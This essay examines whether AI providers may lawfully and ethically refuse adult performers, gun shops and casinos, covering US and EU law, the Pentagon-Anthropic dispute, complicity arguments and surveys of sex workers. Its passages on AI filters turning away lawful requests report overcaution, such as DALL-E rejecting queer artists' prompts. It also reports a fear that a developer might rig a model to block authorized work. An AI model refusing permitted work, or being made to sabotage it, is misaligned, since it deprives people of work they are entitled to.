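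She could also argue that the provider is using her trade as a proxy for her sex. Even if most of the performers it turns away are women, the Unruh Act doesn't allow claims based on unequal effects alone, so she would have to show that the policy was a "subterfuge" for discrimination. Courts sometimes infer this when an activity is closely tied to a group. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in 1993 that "a tax on wearing yarmulkes is a tax on Jews". Very few women make pornography, so it isn't tied to being a woman in that way.

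Proxy claims are more promising when a provider treats similar content differently. Suppose a model writes a love scene for a man and a woman but declines the same scene for two men. A customer could document this by changing the pronouns and resending the request. If a provider built its filter from a list like the Cambria List, which included "transsexuals" among the subjects to avoid, a transgender performer would have good evidence that the filter singled her out.

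### Common carriers and essential facilities

Railroads and telephone companies are common carriers, which must serve everyone on equal terms. To decide whether a company is a common carrier, courts usually ask whether it offers to serve the public without choosing among customers. AI providers sell to almost anyone with a payment card, but they also publish prohibited uses and reserve the right to drop customers. A company can avoid the duty under this test by announcing that it will be selective, so some judges give more weight to market power. Justice Clarence Thomas suggested in 2021 that legislatures might treat dominant digital platforms as carriers. The argument from market power is weaker for AI while several companies offer good models.

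Even a common carrier may be able to refuse sexual content. In the 1980s, Carlin Communications sold recorded sexual messages over Mountain Bell's telephone network in Arizona until Mountain Bell decided to exclude them. A federal appeals court allowed the exclusion in 1987, reasoning that a phone company carrying recordings to thousands of callers was more like a small radio station than a common carrier. An AI provider has an even stronger argument for refusing, because its model would have to write the sexual content, while Mountain Bell only had to carry it.

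The essential-facilities doctrine in antitrust law can require a monopolist to share something its rivals need. Under the usual test, from *MCI v. AT&T* (1983), the plaintiff must show that a monopolist controls an essential facility, that a competitor can't reasonably duplicate it, that the monopolist denied access and that sharing was feasible. The performer doesn't compete with OpenAI, no provider has a monopoly, and she can run a small open-weight model at home. The Supreme Court also said in 2004 that it had never recognized the doctrine.

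Antitrust law would help her more if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had agreed with one another to refuse adult work, since a joint boycott by competitors can be illegal. Their differing rules suggest that each company decided independently, and if so, she has no antitrust claim.

The performer may have a stronger case if she relies on a provider's own statements. Consumer-protection laws forbid deceptive statements, and Anthropic tells customers that it doesn't categorically prohibit any industry. If it then closed accounts simply because their owners made pornography, she could argue that it had misled her. But Anthropic could point to the clause that lets it end a contract for convenience, and even if she won, she might get money rather than an account.

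### European duties to explain

The European Union has done more to regulate how companies explain refusals. Its 2019 regulation on online platforms and their business users requires an intermediary to give reasons when it restricts or suspends a business, and usually 30 days' notice before it ends the service entirely. The regulation defines an intermediary as a service that helps businesses reach consumers and start transactions with them. ChatGPT's shopping feature may qualify. An API that drafts captions doesn't, because it doesn't connect the performer with consumers. The European Commission proposed repealing the regulation in November 2025.

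The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services, which store information for their users, to give reasons when they remove content or suspend accounts. A customized chatbot that a performer in Berlin publishes through OpenAI probably counts as hosted content, so OpenAI would have to tell her why it removed it. A private chat is less clearly covered, since the model generates the answer and she hasn't asked OpenAI to store anything for the public. The Act doesn't require a provider to accept her as a customer, but a right to reasons would still be more than OpenAI promises in its terms.

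### The First Amendment objection

If a US legislature created a duty to serve, providers would probably argue that the duty forced them to speak. Their best precedent is *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a designer create wedding websites for same-sex couples. The state had agreed that the websites would be custom-made and expressive, and that she would gladly serve gay clients on other projects, so the ruling protected her choice of message rather than her choice of customers.

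On that reasoning, a provider could object to writing the performer's captions but would have a much weaker objection to keeping her bookkeeping account. The Court made a similar distinction in *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), when it upheld a law that cut federal funding to universities whose law schools did not give military recruiters equal access. The schools had to send emails and post notices for the recruiters, but the Court considered that speech incidental to a rule about conduct.

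*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Texas and Florida laws that restricted how social networks moderate posts. The majority said that selecting and arranging other people's posts in a feed is expressive, and that a state can't override those choices to achieve what it considers a better balance of views. But the Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had barely considered other services, such as Gmail, Venmo and Uber. A gun shop that uses an API to sort its invoices is more like a Venmo customer than someone posting on a social network. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett also questioned whether any human being has made an expressive choice when a company lets an AI model decide which posts are hateful.

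Courts haven't settled whether a model's output is the provider's speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the Florida case against Character.AI, a federal judge said she was "not prepared to hold" at that early stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the question. *Why we shouldn’t let the government hit mute on AI speech*, by the US free-speech organization FIRE, argues by contrast that "AI speech is speech."

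For a duty to serve, who decided what the model should avoid may matter more than who wrote a particular caption. No OpenAI employee writes or reads the caption, but people at OpenAI decided that its models should rarely write erotica and published that decision in the Model Spec. That looks like an editorial choice, even if the caption is nobody's speech. But the more a provider claims the output as its own expression, the harder it becomes to argue under Section 230 that someone else supplied the information.

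Section 230 also protects refusals. An online service isn't liable for restricting, in good faith, material that it considers lewd or otherwise objectionable, even if the material is constitutionally protected. A provider could use this protection against a state law that required explicit captions, because a state can't override a federal statute.

### Officials who press companies to refuse

The First Amendment restricts governments, not private companies, but a private refusal can count as a government act if an official forced it. Mountain Bell disconnected Carlin's sexual messages after a county prosecutor threatened the phone company with criminal charges. The court treated that disconnection as an act of the state, but it allowed the company to exclude the messages afterward by its own decision.

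In *Backpage v. Dart* (2015), the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, wrote to Visa and Mastercard demanding that they stop processing payments for Backpage, a classified-advertising site with an adult section. Both did so within days. A federal appeals court ordered the sheriff to stop, because an official may not use threats to suppress lawful speech he cannot ban directly. The order applied only to the sheriff, so the card networks remained free to refuse Backpage.

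The Supreme Court confirmed the principle unanimously in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association alleged that New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, had offered to overlook an insurer's other violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Court held that this would be unconstitutional coercion if the allegations were true. Officials may criticize a company's customers and try to persuade the company to drop them, but they may not threaten the company. In 2025, a lower court nevertheless found Vullo immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

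If a senator threatened OpenAI with an investigation unless it stopped serving adult performers, a performer could sue the senator's office or the agency that would carry out the threat. She would have to show that the threat caused OpenAI to refuse her, which is hard when the company had its own reasons to refuse. Winning would remove the pressure, but OpenAI could still decide not to serve her.

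So far, officials have publicly pressured AI companies mostly over politics. According to FIRE, Missouri's attorney general threatened in July 2025 to investigate OpenAI after ChatGPT ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* describes similar threats to Google, Microsoft and Meta. It also reports that Representative Jim Jordan had subpoenaed 16 technology companies that March, seeking evidence that the Biden administration had pushed them to "censor lawful speech" in AI products.

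### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US government attacked Anthropic for refusing too many uses. US defense agencies had used Claude since 2024 under a usage policy whose prohibitions included mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. The Pentagon was in effect demanding the same promise a casino might want from OpenAI, to allow any lawful use.

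The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it didn't, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would bar it from defense work. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which he said could compel Anthropic to serve the military without the company's restrictions. The Pentagon didn't invoke the act against Anthropic, and a performer could never use it, because it exists for national defense. After Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that defense contractors could do no business with it.

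Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for publicly criticizing it. She noted that the Pentagon had given Anthropic a top secret clearance during the two years the restrictions had been in place. In a memo justifying the designation, an official complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Citing *Vullo*, Lin rejected the government's argument that a dispute over contract terms involves no protected speech. But she wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another AI supplier.

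On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected Anthropic's other challenge by two votes to one. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the majority opinion, in which Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech and that the exclusion harmed it, but did not find that the advocacy caused the exclusion. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon had still awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million. The government acted only after negotiations over the contract term broke down. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) also quotes Katsas as writing that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to block authorized work. The dissenting judge thought the statute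 didn't permit the exclusion, and so didn't decide the speech question.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing in mid-November. Anthropic argues that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

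Both rulings resemble parts of *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?*, an essay that the law professor Michael Dorf published on Dorf on Law in March 2026. Dorf imagines a company that sells humane animal traps to the National Park Service for relocating wolves. The agency demands the right to use the traps for any lawful purpose, which might include catching wolves to kill them, and penalizes the company when it refuses. Dorf thinks the refusal is conduct, not speech, even if it is principled. But he says Anthropic could still win by showing that officials were punishing it for what it had said. The two courts disagreed mainly about the evidence for this.

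If refusing a contract term is only conduct, a provider has a weaker First Amendment defense against a law that requires it to accept customers. Neither court decided that question, because the government had penalized Anthropic rather than forcing it to supply anything. Dorf also allows that an AI company might rely on *303 Creative*, because a language model, unlike a trap, is in a sense "built out of expression."

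### Drafting a fair-access duty for AI

The OCC's unpublished 2021 banking rule and Florida's 2023 law suggest what a duty for AI providers might look like. A cautious version could read:

1. A company that hosts a general-purpose AI model and earns more than $1 billion a year may not refuse or close a business customer's account because of the customer's lawful industry.
2. It may refuse an individual customer under written standards that it set in advance and applies to every industry, such as standards on fraud, unpaid bills or past misuse.
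3. It may prohibit a use of the model if the prohibition applies to every customer.
4. It must tell a refused customer which standard it applied and what facts it relied on, unless the law forbids this, and a person must review the decision if the customer asks.

The revenue threshold is arbitrary, but it would spare small companies, for which a few controversial customers matter more. The draft covers accounts and leaves out shopping listings and advertisements, because choosing what to display is closer to the moderation that *Moody* protects. A bolder legislature could replace the third clause with the Pentagon's demand that providers permit all lawful uses.

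| Business | Cautious draft | Duty to permit all lawful uses |
|---|---|---|
| Adult performer | Secure account for schedules and bookkeeping, but no right to explicit captions | Explicit captions, if the law survives a First Amendment challenge |
| Firearms retailer | Secure account, but OpenAI's ban on weapons procurement remains | A chatbot that helps buyers choose a pistol |
| Cannabis dispensary | Nothing, unless "lawful" includes sales that only state law permits | The same problem |
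| Online casino | Secure account, but OpenAI's gambling ban remains | A betting chatbot wherever the casino has a license |

The cautious draft would change little at Anthropic, though it would stop later management from reversing the company's present policy on industries. Its fourth clause would entitle every refused business to an explanation. But the draft has an obvious loophole, because a provider could keep an industry out by prohibiting all customers from doing anything peculiar to that industry. OpenAI's rule on weapons procurement, for example, applies to all customers but makes no difference to a bakery.

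A legislature could close the loophole by making providers justify each ban on a lawful use with the "quantitative, impartial, risk-based standards" of the banking rule. OpenAI might be able to justify its gambling ban with figures on addiction, but it would have more trouble finding figures to justify banning a performer's captions about herself. A regulator would then decide which lawful text a company's model has to write, and courts would probably object for the reasons given in *303 Creative* and *Moody*. The duty to permit all lawful uses would also stop a provider from prohibiting cruel uses that regulators have failed to ban, such as a casino's message urging a gambler to win back the rent money.

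The gun shop may already have some protection in Oklahoma. Oklahoma Statutes' *Discrimination Against Firearm Entities Prohibited for Government Contracts* (2026), in force since 1 November 2025, requires companies with at least ten full-time employees to certify that they don't discriminate against firearms businesses if they want a public contract worth $100,000 or more. The law covers goods and services of any kind, though it doesn't mention AI. OpenAI would have to make this certification to sell ChatGPT to a state university for $100,000.

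Whether OpenAI could truthfully sign depends on how courts read Oklahoma's law, which forbids refusing a firearms business "based solely on its status" and defines that status to include the business's lawful products and services. The Texas law on which it is closely modeled doesn't include those products and services in its definition of discrimination. Because Oklahoma's does, courts might treat a ban on helping people buy guns as discrimination, even though the ban applies to every customer. Oklahoma exempts a platform's policies against listing or selling guns, which covers ChatGPT's shopping feature. OpenAI's advertising policy is less clearly exempt, because it can exclude a gun shop that wants to advertise only boots.

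Oklahoma also makes exceptions for refusals based on a traditional business reason specific to the customer, and for contracts where no bidder can sign or only one supplier is practicable. These exceptions make the law easier for the state to follow, but if every provider refused gun shops, they would also let an agency buy from one of those providers. *The Gun Industry and the New Anti-Boycott Laws* (2024), a law review article about the Texas version, observes that when an industry turns to politicians for relief, it is one sign that shunning the industry has worked.

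The Fair Access to Banking Act, reintroduced in Congress in 2025, would cover banks and card networks but not AI providers. The nearest federal proposal on AI is a discussion draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March 2026. Her office's *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* says the draft would require outside audits to prevent discrimination based on political affiliation. Tech Policy Press' *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* adds that the audits would apply to "high-risk" systems and also check for viewpoint discrimination. A gun shop might persuade an auditor that a provider's rule on weapons reflects a political view. An adult performer would struggle to make a similar case. The draft would also repeal Section 230, which protects companies that refuse material they consider lewd, but she would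 still need another law giving her a right to be served.

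## The ethical arguments: complicity, fair treatment and harm

US law mostly leaves AI providers free to refuse the performer, the gun shop and the casino, so each provider has to decide for itself whether refusing is right. A provider that refuses on moral grounds usually means that it doesn't want to share responsibility for what the customer does. Philosophers call this kind of responsibility complicity, and the argument runs as follows:

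1. The customer does something wrong, even if it is legal.
2. By supplying the customer, the provider contributes to that wrong.
3. The provider knows this and supplies the customer voluntarily.
4. Anyone who knowingly and voluntarily contributes to a wrong shares the blame for it.
5. So the provider would share the blame, and it should refuse unless it has a good enough reason to serve.

### Degrees of complicity

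*On complicity and compromise* (Lepora and Goodin, 2017), a summary of the authors' book, defines complicity as a secondary contribution to a wrong that someone else commits. People who commit a wrong together are more than complicit, because each is fully responsible for it. Someone who only pardons a past wrong is less than complicit, because the pardon can't have helped cause it. Complicity is worse when the contribution is close to the wrong, frequent or hard to undo.

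*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, an outline of the book's argument, gives their formula for blame:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

A contributor's responsibility for wrongdoing depends on whether they acted voluntarily and knew what they were doing. A bank teller who hands over money under threat is not responsible and therefore not to blame. But a contributor who acts freely can be to blame even without sharing the wrongdoer's purpose.

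Suppose a critic of pornography rates the badness of the performer's trade at 10. The provider knows what she sells and could refuse to serve her, so its responsibility is 1. It charges her the same fee however many videos she sells, so its shared purpose with her is 0. The contributions in this table are invented.

| Task | Contribution | Blame |
|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Non-explicit promotional post | 0.1 | 1 |
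| Explicit captions | 0.3 | 3 |

The order matters more than the numbers. Bookkeeping ranks lowest because the performer could do it with a spreadsheet. A promotional post ranks higher because it brings in buyers, and the captions rank higher still because they are part of what buyers pay for. The casino's betting chatbot would rank above all three because it would take the bets itself. If pornography isn't wrong, its badness is zero, and so is the provider's blame for all three of the performer's tasks. A provider that sees nothing wrong with pornography therefore can't give complicity as its reason for refusing them.

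The provider may also not know what the performer does for a living. According to *What is complicity?*, another outline of the same book, people who don't know that they are contributing to a wrong are not complicit in it. This excuses a provider with millions of customers whose expense totals look alike, but not one that deliberately avoids finding out.

The philosopher Christopher Kutz thinks people can be accountable for a collective harm even if their own contribution made no difference. His best-known example is the bombing of Dresden in 1945, in which so many planes took part that one fewer would hardly have changed the result. Kutz still holds each crew accountable because each intentionally took part. Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, extends this principle to anyone who knowingly participates in a collective harm. On either view, a provider can't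 excuse itself by saying that another model would have written the captions. But if knowing participation is enough for blame, we need a reason why the performer's landlord and electricity company don't participate too. A natural answer is that they serve her as they would any other customer, which is also true of a provider that does her bookkeeping.

### The moral case against the industries

Critics of pornography have good evidence that some producers do serious wrong. The writer Andrea Dworkin and the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon drafted a 1983 ordinance for Minneapolis that would have let women sue over pornography. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the material had to be graphic, be sexually explicit, be "the subordination of women" and include at least one of several listed scenarios. At the city's hearings, Linda Boreman, the star of *Deep Throat*, testified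 that her husband had used beatings and threats to force her to make pornography. Audiences had watched the film for a decade and assumed she was performing willingly.

Consent forms don't always reveal coercion or fraud. The operators of GirlsDoPorn, a San Diego website, persuaded young women to sign contracts by promising that the videos would never appear online. In 2020 a court awarded 22 of the women nearly $13 million, and in 2025 a judge sentenced the site's founder to 27 years in prison for sex trafficking. An AI provider that wrote the site's captions would have helped sell those videos, even if it had first checked that the women had signed contracts.

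MacKinnon also objects to pornography that nobody was forced to make. *Is Pornography an Action?* separates her claim that pornography causes harm to women from her claim that it is itself an act of harm. It concludes that her argument supports only the causal claim, though it accepts the philosopher Rae Langton's different argument that pornography is an act of subordination. If pornography is wrong only because of what some viewers go on to do, most captions contribute nothing to the wrong, but if degrading pornography is wrong in itself, a caption for it contributes as soon as the performer posts it.

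MacKinnon supports the causal claim partly by citing rapes in which the attacker copied a particular pornographic scene. West (2022), in *Notes to Pornography and Censorship*, replies that such a man might have raped someone anyway, in which case the pornography made no difference to the number of rapes. A single case can't show whether he would have.

A performer who films herself at home may answer that she chose this work. In *Only Words*, MacKinnon writes that women under pornography "are seen to love and choose our chains". That is a fair warning against taking every smile on camera as consent. But it also makes the performer's own account worthless as evidence, since she would be disbelieved whenever she said she liked her job.

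Critics of gambling focus on which customers the profits come from. A House of Lords committee reported in 2020 that the British industry made 60 percent of its profits from the 5 percent of customers who were problem gamblers or at risk of becoming them. If online casinos elsewhere are similar, most of the profit from a chatbot that keeps people betting would come from this same group.

The case against serving gun shops rests on gun deaths. Nearly 47,000 people in the United States died of gunshot wounds in 2023, more than half of them by suicide. A chatbot that helps a first-time buyer choose a pistol may be helping someone who plans to die by suicide that night. A shop clerk could make the same mistake, but the clerk can see signs of distress, such as crying, that a chatbot can't.

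These objections don't count equally against every business in an industry. A performer who films only herself has deceived nobody and bears no blame for what GirlsDoPorn did, so a provider doesn't take on any of that blame by helping her. Only an objection to pornography as such, like MacKinnon's, applies to her.

### Refusing on grounds of conscience

People may also decline work they believe is wrong, even if others consider it harmless. A copywriter can refuse to write pornographic captions without proving that the captions hurt anyone, because the time and the words would be hers.

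At an AI company, the employees most directly involved would be those who train the model to write explicit captions, which requires reading and judging explicit text. An employee who finds this degrading has a good claim to a different assignment. But the company can usually find someone else to do the work, so the employee's objection is not usually a reason to refuse the customer.

Owners can make a similar claim, but it is less convincing for a large company than for a small one. If the two founders of a startup think pornography is wrong, refusing to serve the industry expresses their shared belief. Executives of a company with thousands of employees and many investors choose for people who disagree with one another. They may still set a moral standard for the company, but they should defend it with reasons, since they can't plausibly say it expresses everyone's conscience.

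Medical ethicists often argue that a doctor who won't provide a lawful treatment should refer the patient to someone who will. An AI provider could easily do something similar by telling the performer clearly, before she pays, that its models won't write explicit captions. It has much less reason to refuse her bookkeeping on grounds of conscience, because it would then be objecting to her rather than to the work.

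### The case for serving

A provider that sells to almost everyone should be able to explain why it makes an exception. The performer's invoices look like a shoe shop's, so totaling the shop's but not hers treats two customers differently when they want the same thing. Because her work is legal, the provider needs a better reason to refuse than its own disapproval. Legality doesn't prove that the work is right, since the law permits plenty of unkind and dishonest behavior.

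Some people do sex work because other jobs don't suit them. The regulator Ofcom published notes from the launch of a report by Fairwork, a labor research project, on four adult platforms. The benefits of online sex work listed in the notes include financial stability and, for people whose disabilities keep them out of mainstream jobs, a chance to earn. A performer with a chronic illness might use a model to plan around bad days or answer routine mail, and she may have few other ways to earn if her business fails.

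The provider's decision can also affect performers' safety, because a model can help them draft demands to remove stolen videos or find threats among several hundred messages. In *Banking Discrimination*, the Free Speech Coalition argues that access to banking also protects people, because financial records help investigators identify trafficking victims and prove coercion. This argument is weaker for AI, since a record such as a filming schedule rarely shows who keeps the money.

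Refusal may also push work toward the companies that critics like least. Survivors Against SESTA's *Platforms which Discriminate Against Sex Workers* says that the high fees of adult-friendly payment processors favor large companies, some with abusive labor practices, over independent performers. AI refusals could have a similar effect, because a large studio can hire copywriters or rent the hardware to run a leading open-weight model.

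Respect for adults' choices is the broadest argument for service, because it applies to writing a porn performer's explicit captions as well as her invoices. She has decided to make pornography, and her subscribers have decided to buy it. The argument is less persuasive for a gambler who has tried to stop and can't. It also supports leaving people alone more strongly than it supports helping them, since someone can respect a friend's decision to become a boxer and still decline to help with the training.

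### What surveys of sex workers have found

Several surveys describe what happens to sex workers when websites and payment firms exclude them. *Erased* (Blunt and Wolf 2020) summarizes a survey by Hacking//Hustling, a group led by sex workers, about changes since April 2018, when federal authorities closed Backpage and FOSTA became law. Of the 98 people who answered online, 72.5 percent reported increased economic instability, and about 81 percent had difficulty advertising. A third said that a payment processor had removed them, though not necessarily after 2018.

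The full report, also called *Erased*, says the group recruited these respondents over one month through Twitter and DecrimNY, a coalition of organizations that work with sex workers. People who follow such groups may be more critical of FOSTA than others, and the survey missed anyone who had lost internet access. The researchers also interviewed 38 members of a Massachusetts organization that serves mostly street-based sex workers. Only 19 percent reported more economic instability. They had depended much less on websites than the online group, so the gap is consistent with the claim that losing websites caused the instability. But the two groups also differed in housing, income and drug use.

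The findings on violence are less clear than the report suggests. In the online group, 36 percent had experienced violence before April 2018 and 33.8 percent had since. These figures can't be compared directly, because the first covers any time before that date and the second covers at most two years. Yet the report describes the 33.8 percent as people who reported an increase in violence from clients. Critics of the industry can also find support in the survey, since 10 percent of the online group and 23 percent of the street-based group said that they had been trafficked, by their own definition of the word.

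The Free Speech Coalition's *Survey of Financial Discrimination Against Workers in the Adult Entertainment Industry* covers 600 people who earned money in the industry between December 2022 and April 2023. Of these, 63 percent had lost an account with a bank or other financial service, and 46 percent of performers had lost a payment app or digital wallet in the previous year. The summary doesn't describe how the trade association found its respondents. The association's *Financial Discrimination and the Adult Industry Report* page invites adult workers to take part and says the data will support its campaign for new banking laws. Workers who had just lost an account had more reason to accept that invitation than those who had never had trouble with a bank.

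A national survey of 440 sex workers gives a lower figure. Woodhull Freedom Foundation (2025) told the FTC that 22.1 percent of respondents had lost access to a payment processor and 32 percent to social media. The surveys asked different people different questions, so none of these percentages is a reliable estimate for all sex workers, but exclusion was common in every survey.

Adult creators can lose existing work as well as accounts. In Valerie Webber's survey of adult creators after Mastercard's 2021 rules, reported by Vice, 15 percent of those who had to remove content had to take down more than 40 percent of their existing work. Smaller creators also seem more vulnerable when conditions get worse. SWR Data's *How Age-Verification Laws Are Cutting Into Creator Income*, based on a 2025 survey of more than 500 creators, found that half of those earning $5,000 a month or less from adult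 work had lost income over the past year, compared with 30 percent of those earning $10,000 or more. The creators blamed age checks, banking restrictions and social media censorship.

None of these surveys measures exclusion from AI. Hacking//Hustling did its research before ChatGPT existed, and the Free Speech Coalition asked about financial services. The nearest evidence is another SWR Data survey, on creators' use of AI, described in Mashable's *Most adult creators use AI in their work, new data says* (2024). SWR Data's co-founder said creators were mainly interested in "an extra set of hands". The losses after Backpage closed are a poor guide to what the performer would lose without that help, because about 40 percent of the online group in *Erased* had found more than half of their clients on Backpage.

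Two studies have examined which content AI companies' systems refuse or filter. *Un-Straightening Generative AI* (2025) collected 2,092 requests that queer artists had made to DALL-E 3, an OpenAI image generator, which rejected 401 of them. Words such as "erotic", "fetish" and "kink" were associated with rejection. The paper warns that this is not a full audit, and the data don't show what the artists lost. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) had people review 500 sentences that AI companies' filters might remove from training data or block. The reviewers would have kept 88.5 percent of the sentences that the training-data filters flagged. They wanted to keep 22 sentences because removing them would make sex workers less visible, but to remove 41 that treated sex workers as sexual commodities, a distinction that a filter reacting only to the topic can't make.

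### Helping performers and replacing them

A provider that wants to protect performers' livelihoods has a reason to write captions for them, but that may also be a reason not to offer a tool that generates pornography for anyone, because the tool could compete with them. nss magazine's *Sex workers are also adapting to AI* reports that many performers fear this competition. Some well-known performers have licensed their likeness for digital clones, but according to the article, this option is mainly open to people with large and loyal audiences.

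Easterbrook-Smith (2025) argues in *Pornographic aura, AI and the value of authenticity* that AI images and videos are unlikely to disrupt the industry much, because viewers value a connection to a real person. The argument is based on earlier research into what viewers want, not on sales data. It also suggests that the performer could harm her own business by letting a model write too many of her messages.

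The closest measurement comes from Pixiv, a site for anime-style art. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* found that illustrators who didn't adopt AI as their main tool posted significantly less after a well-known image generator launched. Comic artists, whose pictures have to match from one panel to the next, were less affected. By analogy, single explicit pictures may be easier to replace than a performer subscribers have followed for years.

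Synthetic pornography has one moral advantage over GirlsDoPorn because nobody can coerce an invented person into appearing in it. But real people whose pictures were used for training may not have agreed to this use. 404 Media's *Homemade Porn Site Promises Not to Train AI on Performers* describes one remedy, the site Lustery's contractual promise not to replace its performers with AI unless they consent. Culture Reframed's *The Present and Future of Adult Entertainment* argues that AI pornography still contributes to the objectification of women, an objection that would apply even if the woman in the picture does not exist.

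Sites that let users request anything also attract requests for content depicting real people. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) examines 14 months of paid requests on Civitai. Sexual and other "not safe for work" content came to make up most of the requests, and some asked for explicit deepfakes even though the site forbade them. Pornographic performers are among the targets. Hawkins and colleagues examined 34,440 AI models of celebrities, and 2,975 had the tag "pornstar". A pornography generator could take a performer's customers and her likeness, so a provider can consistently refuse to run one while writing captions for her.

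### A printer, an accountant and a barrister

Suppose a town's only printer thinks pornography is wrong, and a performer asks him for invoice forms and an explicit poster. If the town had ten printers, few people would mind if he refused the poster. Because he is the only one, refusing means nobody in town can print it, so he in effect decides what the town may see. Many people would still let him refuse, since he would have to make the poster himself. Refusing the forms is much harder to defend, because they contain nothing he objects to and she can't get them elsewhere. AI providers are not in the printer's position as long as performers can use open-weight models, but each additional refusal brings them closer to it.

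An accountant who prepares the tax returns of a licensed Nevada brothel contributes very little to the sale of sex, and his work helps to keep the business honest. Most people who disapprove of brothels would probably not blame him much. But if he notices that the wages of three women all go into one man's bank account, he has a reason to suspect coercion. If he ignores it, he is knowingly helping whoever controls them. A provider that does a brothel's bookkeeping could likewise become blameworthy by ignoring such a warning.

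In England and Wales, self-employed barristers follow the cab-rank rule. A barrister who is available, competent in the area of law and offered a proper fee must generally take the case, whatever they think of the client. Because the rule binds all of them, defending a pornographer does not imply approval of pornography. The rule also reduces the barrister's blame under Lepora and Goodin's formula, since the choice of client is hardly voluntary. A duty to serve could protect AI providers from blame in the same way, but a provider's own promise, which it could withdraw, would protect it less.

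The cab-rank rule exists because a person without a lawyer may lose their freedom or their home. A performer without a chatbot loses much less. Courts also have an opposing lawyer and a judge to correct what a barrister argues, but nobody is there to correct a casino's chatbot when it urges a gambler to bet again. And the rule doesn't oblige a barrister to write the client's advertisements, so it is a better model for giving the performer an account than for writing her captions.

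### The comparison with alcohol

Excessive drinking kills roughly 178,000 people a year in the United States, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, nearly four times as many as guns. Some of them, such as people hit by drunk drivers, never chose the risk. A distillery can get a whiskey advertisement from ChatGPT or Claude, but the performer mostly can't get explicit captions. If providers refuse pornography because of the harm it does, it seems they should refuse whiskey advertisements first.

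A provider could reply that it objects to pornography on grounds other than the number of deaths. MacKinnon argues that pornography subordinates women, and someone who agrees can consistently think that a whiskey advertisement is harmful but not degrading. The provider could also say that an inconsistent refusal may still be right. A person who boycotts one cruel company and overlooks another has done some good, and the way to become consistent is to boycott both.

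This reply is reasonable only if a provider states what it objects to and applies that objection to other cases. If Anthropic objects to degradation, it could allow a performer's affectionate caption about herself and refuse one that presents women as property. If OpenAI objects to gambling because it is addictive, it should explain why a distillery may use its models to sell more whiskey to people who already drink too much.

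## Whether terms of service work as speech rules

A provider that openly states its objections is still deciding what its models will write for millions of people. Critics compare such decisions with speech laws, though the comparison can be taken too far. If ChatGPT refuses to write a caption for a performer, she can still write it herself and post it without being fined.

A de facto speech rule is a private condition that determines whether most speakers can produce lawful expression or whether others can find it. One publisher's editorial choice has little effect on this, because a rejected novelist can send the manuscript to another publisher. If every publisher within reach imposes the same condition, it starts to work like a law. It still differs from state censorship, because a government can punish someone for a banned pamphlet no matter who printed it.

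Legal scholars developed this idea for social media. Klonick's 2018 article *The New Governors* argued that online platforms are "systems of governance" with "little direct accountability to their users". Balkin's *Free Speech Is a Triangle*, from the same year, contrasts the twentieth century's two-sided system of governments against speakers with a triangle whose third corner is the companies that own digital infrastructure. Payment systems belong in that corner, so a performer on a subscription site is already subject to Mastercard's rules. AI providers belong there too, but a model's refusal comes before a post exists, while a social network decides whether to keep one that someone has already written.

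The performer can still write without a model, so the claim to test is that a few companies decide which lawful expression people can make with AI. For that to be true, the rules would have to cover lawful expression, the main providers' rules would have to be alike, refused speakers would have to lack an equal substitute, and the people who write the rules would have to be unaccountable to those affected.

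### Rules about lawful expression

Providers' rules restrict lawful expression. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, collected the April 2024 policies of 30 AI developers and sorted their bans into 127 categories. All 30 developers prohibited illegal content, but only a little over 40 of the categories concerned content that might be illegal. The most common categories were misinformation and harassment, which 26 policies each explicitly banned, while 21 explicitly banned harm to children, including child sexual abuse material. Much misinformation is lawful. In most countries, for example, anyone may write that the moon landing was faked. Klyman interprets the frequency of misinformation bans as a sign that some developers respond more to political and reputational risk than to harm or legal liability.

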